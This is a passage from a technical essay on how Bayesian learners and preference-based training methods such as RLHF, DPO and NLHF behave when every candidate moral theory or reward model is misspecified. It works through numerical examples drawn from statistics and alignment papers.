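Someone designing a building to withstand strong winds wants the largest error to be as small as possible. By this measure, a steep line that starts above a gently rising curve can't be the closest, because it gets further and further from the curve than a gentler line would. The learner should therefore give such steep lines zero credence before it sees any data. But if the learner measures closeness by the smallest error instead, any line that crosses the curve is as close as possible, because its error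 is zero at the crossing. Steep lines are more likely to cross the curve, so they should get more credence than gentle ones.

For example, suppose a gentle line is always between 1 and 3 metres per second below the curve, while a steep line starts 30 below it and ends 40 above. The gentle line is closer if we compare their largest errors (3 against 40), but the steep line is closer if we compare their smallest errors (0, where it crosses the curve, against 1).

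Probably no one would care only about the smallest error, but more ordinary purposes can also conflict. Suppose a line is wrong by 1 metre per second for 99% of storms and by 30 for the most violent 1%, while a rival is wrong by 3 for every storm. The rival has the higher average error, 3 against 1.29, so a forecaster who mostly deals with ordinary storms might reject it. But a builder would choose it, because the violent storms are what destroy buildings.

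Vassend concludes that whether a credence in a false theory is rational depends partly on the learner's goals. In standard decision theory, goals affect how much we value an outcome but not how probable we think it is. Someone could try to preserve this separation by calculating a different probability for each measure of closeness and letting the learner's goals determine which one to use. But still no single credence in a false theory would be right for every purpose.

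### Why measure closeness by KL divergence?

KL divergence is one measure of closeness among many, and it can rank a theory with false verdicts above one whose verdicts are all true. Suppose 90% of people judge every case correctly. One theory gives the right verdict in every case, but its error model predicts that only 80% of people will agree. A rival gives the wrong verdict in 1% of cases, but its error model predicts 90% agreement. The theory with the right verdicts has an average divergence of 0.037 nats, and the rival has 0.018. After 1,000 judgments, the odds typically favour the rival by about 200 million to 1. The rival would rank lower if we measured closeness by the largest divergence in any kind of case, or by the share of correct verdicts.

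KL divergence is exactly the right measure for some purposes, such as betting repeatedly on people's answers. If a gambler always divides all their money among the possible answers in proportion to a theory's predictions, the theory's KL divergence is the amount by which it lowers the average growth rate of their money, compared with using the actual probabilities. A learner that wants to do what is right needs a different reason to rely on the KL-closest theory. Bayes' rule favours that theory, but this explains only how it came to have so much credence, not why it would be a good guide. The earlier bound on regret provides a reason only when losses depend on the judgments that the theory predicts.

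Choosing a better measure will also be harder for a moral learner than for a builder. The builder knows that collapsing buildings are bad, whatever the relationship between pressure and wind speed turns out to be, but the learner's candidate theories differ on which errors are worst.

### From credence to expected value

Even with the right measure, the learner would need a reason to base decisions on these credences. The usual method is to choose the act with the highest expected value, weighting each theory's valuation by the learner's credence in it. Suppose the learner has a credence of 0.7 in a welfare theory and 0.3 in a rights theory, and both theories measure value in the same units. The welfare theory values one act at 10 and the alternative at 0, while the rights theory values them at 0 and 20. The first act has an expected value of 7 and the second 6, so the learner chooses the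 first, which the welfare theory favours.

This would be reasonable if one of the theories were true, because the act would then have a 70% chance of being worth 10. But here 70% is the chance that the welfare theory is closest to the truth, not that its values are correct. The true theory, which isn't on the list, might value the act at −1,000, and the welfare theory could still be the closest candidate overall because it does better than the rights theory in other cases.

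Sprenger's interpretation doesn't solve this problem. If the credences depend on supposing that one of the candidates is true, the calculation shows which act would be best if one of them were true. Someone may be 90% confident that, if tomorrow is dry, the park will be a better place for a party than the town hall. That confidence gives them no reason to choose the park when they know it will rain.

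People often act successfully on false models, as defenders of the method could point out, but they usually have some idea of how wrong the models are. A builder who knows that a line is never wrong by more than 3 metres per second can add 3 to its prediction and be safe. The builder needs to know this limit even if the line is certain to be the closest one available. A moral learner would similarly need to know a limit on how far the closest theory's values are from the true ones, and high credence doesn't provide one.

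### What economists can learn from the best fit

Economists often fit a false model to learn about something real, such as the effect of a policy. In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) ask when a Bayesian decision-maker should rely on the pseudo-true value, which is the best-fitting value of the quantity of interest in a false model. They assume that the decision-maker knows the exact distribution of the data, so any remaining uncertainty comes from flaws in the model, and a larger sample would not reduce it.

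One of their examples is about the average effect of a treatment. Suppose a government wants to know how much a training course would raise the average person's annual earnings, so that it can set the right subsidy. People who choose to take the course may differ from those who don't, so the government runs three lotteries. Winners of the first get a free place, winners of the second get a place near home, and winners of the third get a personal invitation. Each lottery shows the effect of the course on the people who enrol because they won.

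The three estimates are £1,800, £2,000 and £2,200. They would be the same if the course helped everyone equally, so a model that assumes equal effects is false. If the lotteries are equally effective at persuading people and the government gives their results equal weight, the pseudo-true value is £2,000. The average effect on the whole population could still be £500 or £5,000, because people none of the lotteries would persuade might benefit much less or much more.

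Andrews and colleagues write the model as a set of equations,

Y − Xθ = 0

where θ is the quantity of interest and Y and X come from the data. In the example, Y is the list of three estimates and X is a list of three ones. When the model is false, the left-hand side at the true θ is not zero but some list of errors, η. The pseudo-true value is the value of θ that minimises the weighted sum of squares

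Q(θ) = (Y − Xθ)ᵀ W (Y − Xθ)

where the matrix W determines how much each equation counts. They call the minimum J. With equal weights of 1, J is 200² + 0² + 200², or 80,000. If the errors could be anything at all, every value of θ would be compatible with the data, so what the government can conclude depends on its prior beliefs about the errors.

Their first result describes when Q contains everything in the data that matters for the decision. They assume that the decision-maker expects the errors to average zero and doesn't think they depend on X. Then Q is enough if and only if the decision-maker considers all errors of the same overall size equally likely, whatever their direction. In the example, the decision-maker must think it just as likely that all three estimates are £200 too high as that two are £200 too high and the third is £200 too low.

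The decision-maker needs a much stronger belief to justify using the pseudo-true value as if it were the true one. It must have expected the errors to be negligible and considered large ones extremely improbable, as they are under a narrow bell curve. Suppose the government had no prior opinion about the course's effect but believed that the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of £10. It would then be 95% confident that the true average effect was within about £11 of £2,000, even though two of its estimates are £200 away from that figure. It would know that the errors were far larger than it had expected, but would conclude that they were barely larger than the smallest errors consistent with the data.

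This confidence is fragile. Suppose the government had allowed one chance in a million that the standard deviation of the errors was £1,000 instead of £10. Estimates £400 apart are so improbable under the smaller figure that, after seeing them, the government would favour the larger one by more than 10¹⁶⁰ to 1. Its 95% margin would then be about £1,130, a hundred times wider. Andrews and colleagues prove this more generally. If the estimates don't fit the model perfectly, then as the errors that the decision-maker mainly expects shrink towards zero, its conclusions come to depend entirely on its prior belief in a broader range of errors, however slight that belief is.

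Confidence in the pseudo-true value also fails if large errors are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose a decision-maker expects tiny errors, then learns that the overall error is at least £200. If their prior is a narrow bell curve, they will conclude that the error is very unlikely to be as much as £400. Under some priors that make large errors less rare, there is still a substantial chance that it is £400 or more, however small they expected it to be.

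### Intervals that widen as the fit gets worse

Andrews and colleagues also offer a more useful result. For any prior that meets the conditions of their first result, they construct an interval around the pseudo-true value:

pseudo-true value ± t · σ · √( J / (k − p) )

Here k is the number of equations and p is the number of unknown quantities. The critical value t comes from Student's t distribution with k − p degrees of freedom, and σ depends on X and W. In the example, k is 3, p is 1, σ is 1/√3 and t is 4.30 for a 95% interval, which runs from about £1,500 to £2,500. If the estimates had been £1,000, £2,000 and £3,000, the interval would have been five times as wide, from about −£480 to £4,480.

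A common alternative is to assume a limit on the total size of the errors and accept every value of θ that keeps them within it. Suppose the government assumes that the squared errors add up to at most 2 million. With the original estimates, the average effect must lie between £1,200 and £2,800. With the more scattered estimates, the squared errors add up to 2 million even at the best-fitting value, £2,000, so that is the only value accepted. A worse fit therefore makes the answer look more precise. The interval that Andrews and colleagues propose avoids this problem and requires no limit on the errors.

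The 95% is an average, however. Before seeing the data, a decision-maker whose prior meets the conditions gives a 95% probability that the interval will contain the true value. After seeing a particular data set, it may be more or less confident than that. The method also requires more equations than unknowns. With only one lottery, the best-fitting value would match the single estimate exactly, leaving no misfit from which to calculate the interval's width.

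### Applying the results to moral theories

Andrews and colleagues prove their results for linear models that minimise squared error, and extend the intervals to other models that are approximately linear when the errors are small. Their work is not about KL divergence or ethics, so any application to moral theories is an inference.

The comparison is closest when moral theories differ only in a weight. Suppose people's judgments about donations imply that a stranger's welfare counts 0.18 times as much as one's own, while their judgments about rescues imply 0.20 and those about sharing food imply 0.22. The same calculation as before gives a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.25. In the earlier example, where whoever helps a stranger loses one unit of welfare, the learner should therefore help when the stranger's gain exceeds a threshold somewhere between 4 and about 6.7 units. It can be fairly confident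 about helping when the gain is 10 and refusing when it is 2. If the three weights were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the interval would run from −0.05 to 0.45, and the learner couldn't rule out that strangers' welfare doesn't matter.

This assumes that a true weight exists. A training course has an average effect whatever model economists use, but if morality consists of rights and duties, there may be no correct weight to give strangers' welfare. The learner could instead estimate how much better one act is than another, if the true theory allows such comparisons.

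It is harder to defend the assumption that errors are equally likely to point in any direction. The width of the interval depends on J, which measures how much the three kinds of judgment disagree. An error shared by all three moves the best-fitting weight without changing J. Andrews and colleagues can still guarantee average coverage because their priors make such shared errors rare. In ethics, however, the errors may well be shared. Self-interest, for example, could lead people to underrate strangers in their judgments about donations, rescues and food.

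A learner that expects shared errors can allow for them in its choice of W, which according to Andrews and colleagues should reflect beliefs about which errors are likely. If it assumes that the errors in the three weights have a correlation of 0.8, its original interval becomes 3.6 times as wide and runs from 0.02 to 0.38. But it has to get the 0.8 from another source, because these judgments don't reveal the error they share. If all three kinds of judgment implied a weight of exactly 0.20, J would be 0, and the interval would shrink to a single point whatever correlation the learner assumed. The weight could still be wrong, just as the theory that permitted the town to divert the river was wrong even though its divergence was zero.

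## What has happened when systems learn values by best fit?

Companies that build language models already do something close to what the moral learner does. They fit a simple model of value to people's choices, then train a system to act on it. Researchers who study this training mathematically can specify the true values in advance, so they can calculate the regret that a moral learner cannot observe.

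### From comparisons to behaviour

A language model first learns to continue text. To make it more useful, a company shows people pairs of responses to the same prompt and asks which they prefer. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then has two stages. In the first, the company fits a reward function, which gives each response a score r, by assuming that

probability of preferring x to y = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x) − r(y)]))

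This is the Bradley–Terry model. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, and a response that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' formula for choices has the same form when there are only two options. The company picks the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

In the second stage, the company trains the language model's policy, meaning the probabilities it gives to different responses, to earn a high reward. The company subtracts a penalty from that reward for moving away from the original model. The penalty is also a KL divergence, between the new and old response probabilities, multiplied by a number that sets its strength.

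The first stage closely resembles choosing a KL-closest moral theory. The candidates are the available reward functions, the error model is the Bradley–Terry formula, and the case mix is how often people compare each pair. With enough data, the company therefore ends up with the KL-closest candidate, as a Bayesian learner would.

The analogy does not extend to what is being learned. Even a perfect fit would show only which responses people say they prefer, and they may prefer a flattering response to an accurate one. The theorems below set this problem aside by treating people's preferences as the standard, which rules out the kind of bias the townspeople had about their river. A moral learner could face both that bias and the failures the theorems describe, so a training method that avoided those failures could still produce bad moral advice.

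### A fit that favours the second-best response

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs less computation because it doesn't train a separate reward function. Instead, it calculates rewards from the policy. Apart from a constant that cancels in comparisons, a response's reward is the penalty strength times the logarithm of the factor by which the response's probability has changed since training began. Training adjusts the policy until these implied rewards fit people's choices as well as possible. DPO would give the same result as RLHF if the policy could assign any probabilities. But a real model has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so it can represent only some reward functions.

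Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that with unlimited data DPO selects the available reward function that minimises

Σ n(x, y) · D(x, y)

where n(x, y) is the number of times people compare x with y, and D(x, y) is the KL divergence between the actual and predicted choices for that pair. They call this a reverse-KL projection, but the actual probabilities come first in their formula, as they do in the moral learner's divergence. DPO therefore depends on the case mix in the same way as the moral learner.

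They then construct an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, so the second is best. The policy has one adjustable number, a, and can only express rewards of the form (a, −a, 0). No value of a is right, because the first and second responses can't both score above the third. The original model gives each response a probability of one third, so its average reward is 1.

Suppose 98 of every 100 comparisons are between the first and third responses, and each of the other two pairs comes up once. The first response beats the third 73% of the time, which a = 1 would predict exactly. The two rare pairs lower the best-fitting value only slightly, to about 0.91. This gives the best response a fitted reward of −0.91, the lowest of the three. With a penalty strength of 1, the trained policy gives the first response a probability of 64% and the best response only 10%. Training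 therefore makes the policy worse, lowering its average true reward to 0.85.

A much better policy was available at a = −1. It gives the best response a probability of 67% and earns 1.42 on average, about what RLHF would achieve with the true rewards and the same penalty. But its implied rewards predict the wrong winner in the most common comparison, so they diverge from people's choices by 0.45 nats on average, compared with 0.02 for the policy that DPO selects. More data wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data. It also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and that optimisation is perfect.

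A different mix of comparisons would help. If all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting a is about −0.43, and the average reward rises to 1.17. If comparisons between the first and third responses make up more than about 65% of the total, and the other two pairs are equally common, the fit disfavors the best response. The original model gives each response a probability of a third, so producing every response reasonably often isn't enough to prevent this.

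The example proves that DPO can reduce the reward it is meant to increase. It has only three responses and one adjustable number, so it can't show how often this happens in models with billions of parameters.

### Repairing the fit

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to each response's reward. It permits only adjustments that, to a first approximation, do not change which policy is best. In the example, AuxDPO can add the same amount c to the first and second responses. A small change in the policy moves probability from one of these to the other, so adding c to both does not affect whether the change is an improvement. The available rewards are (c + a, c − a, 0), and c = 1.5 with a = −0.5 matches the true rewards exactly, whatever the mix of comparisons. After training, the company discards c and keeps the policy with a = −0.5, which favours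 the best response.

When the penalty is strong enough to keep the policy near the original model, AuxDPO provably comes as close as required to the policy that RLHF would choose if it knew the true rewards. It can fall short when the penalty is weaker. At a strength of 1, the policy in the example gets a reward of 1.20 instead of 1.42.

They also tested AuxDPO on three open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They used two benchmarks, one of exam questions and one of good and bad responses to prompts, and trained each model either on part of the benchmark or on a separate collection of preferences. AuxDPO improved accuracy more than DPO in all 12 comparisons, although another method, IPO, beat it in one. The largest model answered 25.4% of the exam questions correctly before training. Training on the separate collection raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO made the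 model less accurate in five of the ten subjects listed separately, including law and history. Training on questions from the benchmark itself narrowed the gap, with DPO reaching 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%.

These results measure accuracy, so they are only weak evidence about whether the trained models do what people value. They also don't prove that misspecification caused DPO's poorer results, since extra adjustable numbers might help for other reasons. However, AuxDPO also did significantly better when the researchers let only a small part of the model change, as one would expect if the problem was too few available reward functions.

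Comparisons also don't show how much better one response is than the other. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add an estimate of this gap, which often comes from another language model. They prove that accurate ratings can greatly reduce the amount of data required. In their tests on three models, the two methods with the highest average win rates against the original model both used ratings. But their proofs assume that the available policies include the ideal one, an assumption that Gopalan and colleagues reject, so the theorems don't apply to a learner whose candidates are all false.

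### One reward for people who disagree

In the three-response example, everyone has the same true rewards. When people disagree, a single reward function can be misspecified even if it can give any score to any response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if all pairs are equally common, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

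Suppose 60% of people value response A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0, B at 2 and C at 1. On average, A is worth 6, B 1.4 and C 0.4. If people always choose the response they value more, A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The best fit therefore puts B first, and predicts that 58% of people will prefer B to A when only 40% do. If the company removed C from the data, A would come first, even though nobody's opinion of A or B changed.

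Siththaranjan and colleagues give a general proof that the fit can get the order wrong even when the majority in every pair favours the response with the higher average value. In a simpler case, the majority favours the worse response and the fit can follow it. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. If mentioning the grant makes a response 1 unit worse for 80% of users and 50 units better for the other 20%, it raises the average value by 9.2 units. But the response that mentions the grant loses 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. As in the lying example, the fit depends on how many people are affected, not on how much is at stake for them.

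They also prove that, under mild conditions, the fitted reward ranks responses by average value if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The Pell Grant breaks this condition because a few people care about it far more than anyone cares about the alternatives. They prove that no method that outputs a definite ranking from anonymous comparisons can always recover the order of average values, even with unlimited data.

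They measured the effect of combining different standards using a real dataset in which people judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested the fitted rewards on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce harmful content. A reward fitted only to helpfulness scored the harmful response above the safe one for 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a reward fitted only to harmlessness and 25% for one fitted to both. When they instead fitted a range of possible scores to each response and judged it by the bottom of its range, the figure fell from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary judgments of helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. These tests show that the single score hid a conflict in the data, though they tested only the rewards, not chatbots trained on them.

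### How much average value does the fit lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the single fitted reward as the utility function of a "mythical user" who best explains everyone's choices. They ask how badly real users could fare when a company trains a model to please this one. Their measure is the distortion,

distortion = highest achievable average utility / average utility achieved

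where a method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take for any population. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that users could get half of what was possible. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses by a Bradley–Terry formula with reliability β. If people prefer the worst possible response to the best possible one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

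Because people sometimes choose the response they value less, and do so more often when the difference is small, their choices now carry some information about how much they care. But this isn't enough to avoid all loss. Suppose 2.3% of people value response A at 1 and the many other responses at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and the others at 0.01. The minority almost always chooses A. The majority barely favours the alternatives, so it chooses them only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel out, and every comparison is an even split. With one comparison per person, no method can tell A from the rest, although its average utility is 0.023 and theirs is 0.0098. The ratio between these is 2.34, which is the value at β = 4.6 of the formula

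(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Gölz and colleagues prove that every method has at least this much distortion if each person makes only one comparison. They also prove that Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) never has more. NLHF looks for a mixture of responses that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other permitted mixture, rather than fitting rewards. It can therefore represent cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that Bradley–Terry scores can't express such cycles, though researchers have found them in human preferences.

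The bounds for the different methods are:

| Training method | Policy can change freely | Policy must stay near the original model |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | Equal to the formula (2.34 at β = 4.6) | Equal to the formula |
| RLHF and DPO | At most the square of the formula (5.5 at β = 4.6), and at least about β when β is large | Can grow exponentially with β, or have no limit if the choice of one response in a pair affects the choice of the other |

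DPO and RLHF share a row because Gölz and colleagues assume the policy can give any probabilities to the responses. Gopalan and colleagues drop this assumption, which reveals an additional way for DPO to go wrong.

The exponential result comes from another constructed example. Suppose 95% of people value response A at 0.22, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 5% value B at 1 and A and C at 0. Nearly all comparisons involve C, which usually wins. Because of its few supporters, B beats C 5.9% of the time, while A beats C only 5.1% of the time, so B gets a higher fitted reward than A. Suppose also that the original model almost never produces C, and that the limit on how far training can change the model keeps C rare. Training then favours B, with an average utility of 0.05, over A, with 0.21. If the trained model could readily produce C, which has the highest fitted reward, ranking B above A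 would be harmless.

The loss increases when people choose more reliably. If they choose the worst possible response over the best only once in 10,000 times, the majority almost never votes for A or B over C, so a tiny minority can decide which of the two does better. In a version where 1 person in 2,000 supports B and everyone else values A at 0.11, the fit still ranks B above A, but A is now about 220 times as good on average. More reliable choices therefore don't protect a learner whose single reward function can't represent the disagreement.

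These results are theoretical, and Gölz and colleagues report no measurements of distortion in trained models. Their exponential example also requires people to compare responses that the original model rarely gives. They leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses appear as often as that model would normally give them.

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that NLHF's guarantee still holds when training penalises changes to the model instead of capping them, provided the comparison is with policies that move no further. But *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers the average over the whole population, not particular groups of users, so a minority can get a very poor result even when distortion is low.

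### When everyone prefers the other response

A fitted reward can even contradict a unanimous judgment. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers x to y, x gets the higher score. Bradley–Terry rewards meet this requirement when they can give any score to any response. But a company also needs to score responses nobody has compared, so it calculates the reward from a response's features, which restricts the scores it can give. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that Pareto optimality can fail for rewards that are weighted sums of features, whether they are fitted with the Bradley–Terry model or any of a wide class of similar methods.

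Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with an example that needs only one person. Suppose each response has two features, and the person's value for it is half the first feature plus the second:

Response A: features (1, 0), value 0.5

Response B: features (0, 0), value 0

Response C: features (−0.1, 0.1), value 0.05

The person prefers A to C and C to B. Suppose the total size of the fitted weights is limited (their squares must add up to 1). A differs from the other responses much more than they differ from each other, so the best fit puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, which sets A apart. The weights are about 1 and 0.06, which give C a score of −0.09, below B's score of 0. The best fit gets the small comparison between C and B wrong because these weights do better on the two large comparisons, between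 A and each of the others.

When several people disagree, the best fit keeps the weights small even if nobody imposes a limit. Large weights produce confident predictions, and a confident prediction about a disputed pair is very wrong for everyone who judged the pair the other way. With small weights, a judgment that everyone shares can be outweighed by the larger differences on which they disagree.

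Hollender and Kraiczy apply this to models trained on written principles, treating each principle as a voter. A response could then be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still receive a higher reward. They prove that this problem can persist with more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and some simple neural networks of fixed width. They also prove that, under further assumptions, weighted sums do satisfy Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the compared responses are always equally far apart. These conditions are idealised, and even when they hold, the fit may contradict majorities that are consistent with one another.

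The evidence that such failures occur in practice is more limited. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) let each response's reward differ from the weighted sum by some amount, then look for weights that keep both these differences and the number of violated preferences small. On a dataset of real people's preferences, their weighted sum violated 16.12% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. The best-fitting reward therefore violated some preferences that another weighted sum could satisfy. They also note a correctable error in the proof by Ge and colleagues.

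But most of the violations remained, and in some cases no choice of weights can remove them all. If three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a weighted sum can only rank them in increasing or decreasing order, unless it scores them all equally. If everyone thinks the middle one is best, every candidate that doesn't score all three equally will contradict them.

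## What can a learner do instead when no candidate theory fits?

When everyone prefers the middle of three responses but no candidate theory ranks it first, the obvious remedy is to add one that does. The learner must first notice that none of its candidates fits, and its credences won't show this because they only compare the candidates with one another.

### Checking the fit and adding candidates

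Gelman and Shalizi recommend comparing a fitted model directly with the data, which requires no rival model. In a posterior predictive check, the statistician uses the model to simulate many data sets the same size as the real one, then looks for ways the real one stands out. In the running example, one theory predicts that 80% of people will judge an act wrong, its rival predicts 10%, and the actual figure is 90%. After 100 answers, the odds favoring the first theory over its rival are typically more than 10⁷⁴ to 1. Yet only about 6 in every 1,000 surveys of 100 people simulated from that theory would contain 90 or more "wrong" answers.

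The learner has to decide which figures to compare. Suppose a theory predicts 80% for every kind of case, but the real figure is 95% for half the cases and 65% for the other half. The overall figure matches, so the learner would find the error only by checking each kind of case separately. Gelman and Shalizi describe a study of American voters that began by assuming that income affected people's votes equally in every state. Graphs for each state showed that it didn't. When the researchers let the effect vary by state, they found a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

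With enough data, any false model will fail some check. Gelman and Shalizi therefore check models to learn how they fail and whether the failures affect the conclusions that matter.

When two models each seem partly right, they prefer to build a larger one that includes both as special cases. The total and average views of population can be combined in this way. Suppose the value of a population of N people is

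average welfare × Nᵏ

This is the total view when k = 1 and the average view when k = 0. In the experiments by Caviola and colleagues, participants on average leaned towards 100,000 people at +90 over 1,000 at +100, were close to neutral when the larger population was at +70, and preferred the smaller one when the larger was at +50. Neither view fits all three answers, but the combined theory does if k is 0.077. But participants also preferred the 1,000 people to a billion at +50, and with that k the combined theory scores the billion almost 50% higher. Matching this preference requires a k below 0.05, and the theory then clearly favours the 1,000 people in the +70 comparison, where participants were close to neutral.

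The learner could make the theory even more flexible. But Gelman and Shalizi warn that a model broad enough to cover everything compatible with our prior knowledge would be impossible to work with or interpret. A very flexible moral theory would also fit people's biases as easily as their insights.

A failed check also doesn't show which part of the model is at fault. Gelman and Shalizi note that a prior and a likelihood have observable implications only in combination. The same is true of a moral theory and its error model. Suppose the learner in the river example had considered only the theory that forbids the diversion, and had assumed that 30% of people err at random. It would expect 30% of people to call the diversion permissible, but find that 70% do. It could fit this result perfectly either by allowing for self-interest in the error model or by changing the theory so that it permits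 the diversion.

Sorting the answers by who uses the water would help, because random error can't explain why users approve so much more often than others. But if the learner doesn't think to record who uses the water, the theory that permits the diversion will pass every check.

### Letting stakes affect the updating

In the lying example, theory A, which excuses comforting lies, predicts better than theory B, which condemns all lies, because presents come up more often than doctors. But mistakes about doctors do 1,000 times as much harm. The learner could correct this by multiplying the logarithm of each judgment's probability by a weight that reflects the stakes. Suppose the weight is 1 for judgments about doctors and 0.001 for all others. A thousand judgments typically include ten about doctors, of which nine condemn the lie. These ten favour B by 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to 1. The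 40 judgments about presents reduce this only to about 40 million to 1, whereas ordinary updating favoured A by about 8 × 10²² to 1.

The ratio between the weights determines which theory wins in the long run, and their size determines how quickly it wins. With weights of 1,000 and 1, a single answer about a doctor would multiply or divide the odds by 9¹⁰⁰⁰, so the learner would be practically certain after one such answer, even though one answer in ten is mistaken.

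A more radical method drops the probabilities and updates on losses. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* gives the general rule, which has a long history in machine learning and which the statisticians Bissiri, Holmes and Walker also studied:

new credence ∝ prior credence × exp(−η × total loss)

The learning rate η sets how strongly the evidence counts. If the loss is −ln(probability of the judgment) and η is 1, this is Bayes' rule. But the loss can also be the harm that would result from acting on the theory. Suppose the learner finds out this harm after each case, and over 100 typical cases it totals 1,000 units for A and 4 for B. If η is 0.01, the odds favour B by exp(9.96), or about 21,000 to 1. With this loss, credence settles on the candidate with the lowest average loss instead of the lowest divergence.

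However, the losses don't determine η. If η were 0.0001, the same evidence would favour B by only 1.1 to 1. Doubling the unit of harm has the same effect as doubling η, so the units matter here for the same reason they mattered when comparing regret across theories.

A harder problem is that the theories disagree about the stakes. According to A, the doctor's lie is a kindness, so forbidding it is a small mistake and permitting it is no mistake. The learner will choose A if it gives every kind of case the same weight, as A might imply, but B if it uses B's weights. If it averages the two sets of weights, it will choose B when B's weights count for more than about 0.3% of the average, because a judgment about a doctor then counts more than four times as much as one about a present.

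This gives more influence to theories with exaggerated claims about the stakes, though it might seem suitably cautious. A theory on which every white lie is a catastrophe could also determine the learner's choice with very little credence. Philosophers call this the problem of fanaticism. To avoid it, the learner has to decide which claims about the stakes are reasonable, which requires a moral view it trusts independently of the updating.

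Weighting also does not correct shared bias. If the learner recognises that diverting a river is a grave matter and gives judgments about it more weight, it will become certain of the permissive theory even sooner.

### Updating more slowly

So far the posterior has reached the KL-closest theory, and we have asked whether that theory is a good guide. With many flexible candidates, the posterior may not reach that theory. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* simulates data in which one quantity, Y, averages zero at every value of another, X. About half the points have X and Y both exactly zero, and the rest are spread over a range of X, with Y scattered around zero. The candidates are polynomials, from a flat line to degree 50, and all assume that Y is equally scattered at every value of X.

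That assumption is false, but the flat line at zero is still an excellent candidate. It has the lowest KL divergence, gives the correct average, and accurately predicts the size of its typical error. Yet with 100 points, Bayesian updating produced a wavy curve that predicted badly. In the main experiments, the posterior moved to increasingly complex candidates as the sample grew. When the scatter was the same everywhere, ordinary updating worked very well. These results come from simulations, not a proof, and the study leaves open how often this failure happens with real data.

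This happens because a mixture of bad candidates can predict better than the best single one. Suppose opinion about an act is evenly split. One theory predicts that 25% of people will judge it wrong, another predicts 75%, and a third predicts 40%. The third is closest, with an average logarithmic penalty of 0.714 nats per judgment, but an even mixture of the other two predicts 50% and has a penalty of only 0.693. With only two bad theories, this advantage soon disappears because the credences drift away from an even split. A large family of complex curves can maintain it. Their mixture can make confident predictions where X is zero and uncertain ones elsewhere, which matches the data better than any single candidate could.

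The study's remedy is to raise each judgment's probability to the power η, a learning rate below 1. At η = 0.4, an answer that would have multiplied the odds by 9 multiplies them by only 2.4. At η = 0, the learner never changes its mind. To choose a rate, the SafeBayes method goes through the data in order and calculates, for each possible rate, the expected penalty for predicting the next observation with a candidate drawn at random from the current posterior. It picks the rate with the lowest total penalty. In the example of the evenly split opinion, drawing one of the two bad theories at random has an average penalty of 0.837 nats, so the third theory correctly scores better. For the 100 points, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted very well.

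Moral evidence could cause similar trouble. Nearly everyone agrees that torturing someone for fun is wrong, but opinions about many other acts are divided. An error model with a single error rate would be wrong in much the same way as the assumption of equal scatter. This shouldn't be a problem with a short list of theories, but it might be for a learner that keeps adding flexible candidates when checks fail.

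Slower updating also makes near-ties less misleading. In the earlier example of two equally bad theories, a learning rate of 0.4 reduces the odds from a 55 to 45 split in answers from about 59,000 to 1 to 81 to 1. But a constant learning rate doesn't change which candidate has the lowest divergence. In the lying example, 1,000 judgments at a rate of 0.4 still typically give odds of about 1.4 billion to 1 in favour of A.

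The learner also loses the ability to hedge as its credence concentrates on one theory. Suppose a doctor asks whether to comfort a patient with a lie. According to theory A the lie gains 1 unit of value, and according to theory B it loses 1,000. If the learner maximises expected value and treats the two theories' units as comparable, it will advise against the lie until the odds on A exceed 1,000 to 1, and will recommend the lie after that. Reaching those odds typically takes about 130 judgments with ordinary updating and about 330 with a rate of 0.4.

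The evidence has only shown that A predicts better, though, and B is still right about the doctor. The learner could keep hedging by lowering its rate as the evidence grows, so that all the evidence together never counts for more than 100 ordinary judgments. The odds on A would then typically stay at or below 195 to 1, and the learner would never advise the lie. But it could also never become confident about anything that takes more than 100 judgments to establish.

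### Preparing for the worst case nearby

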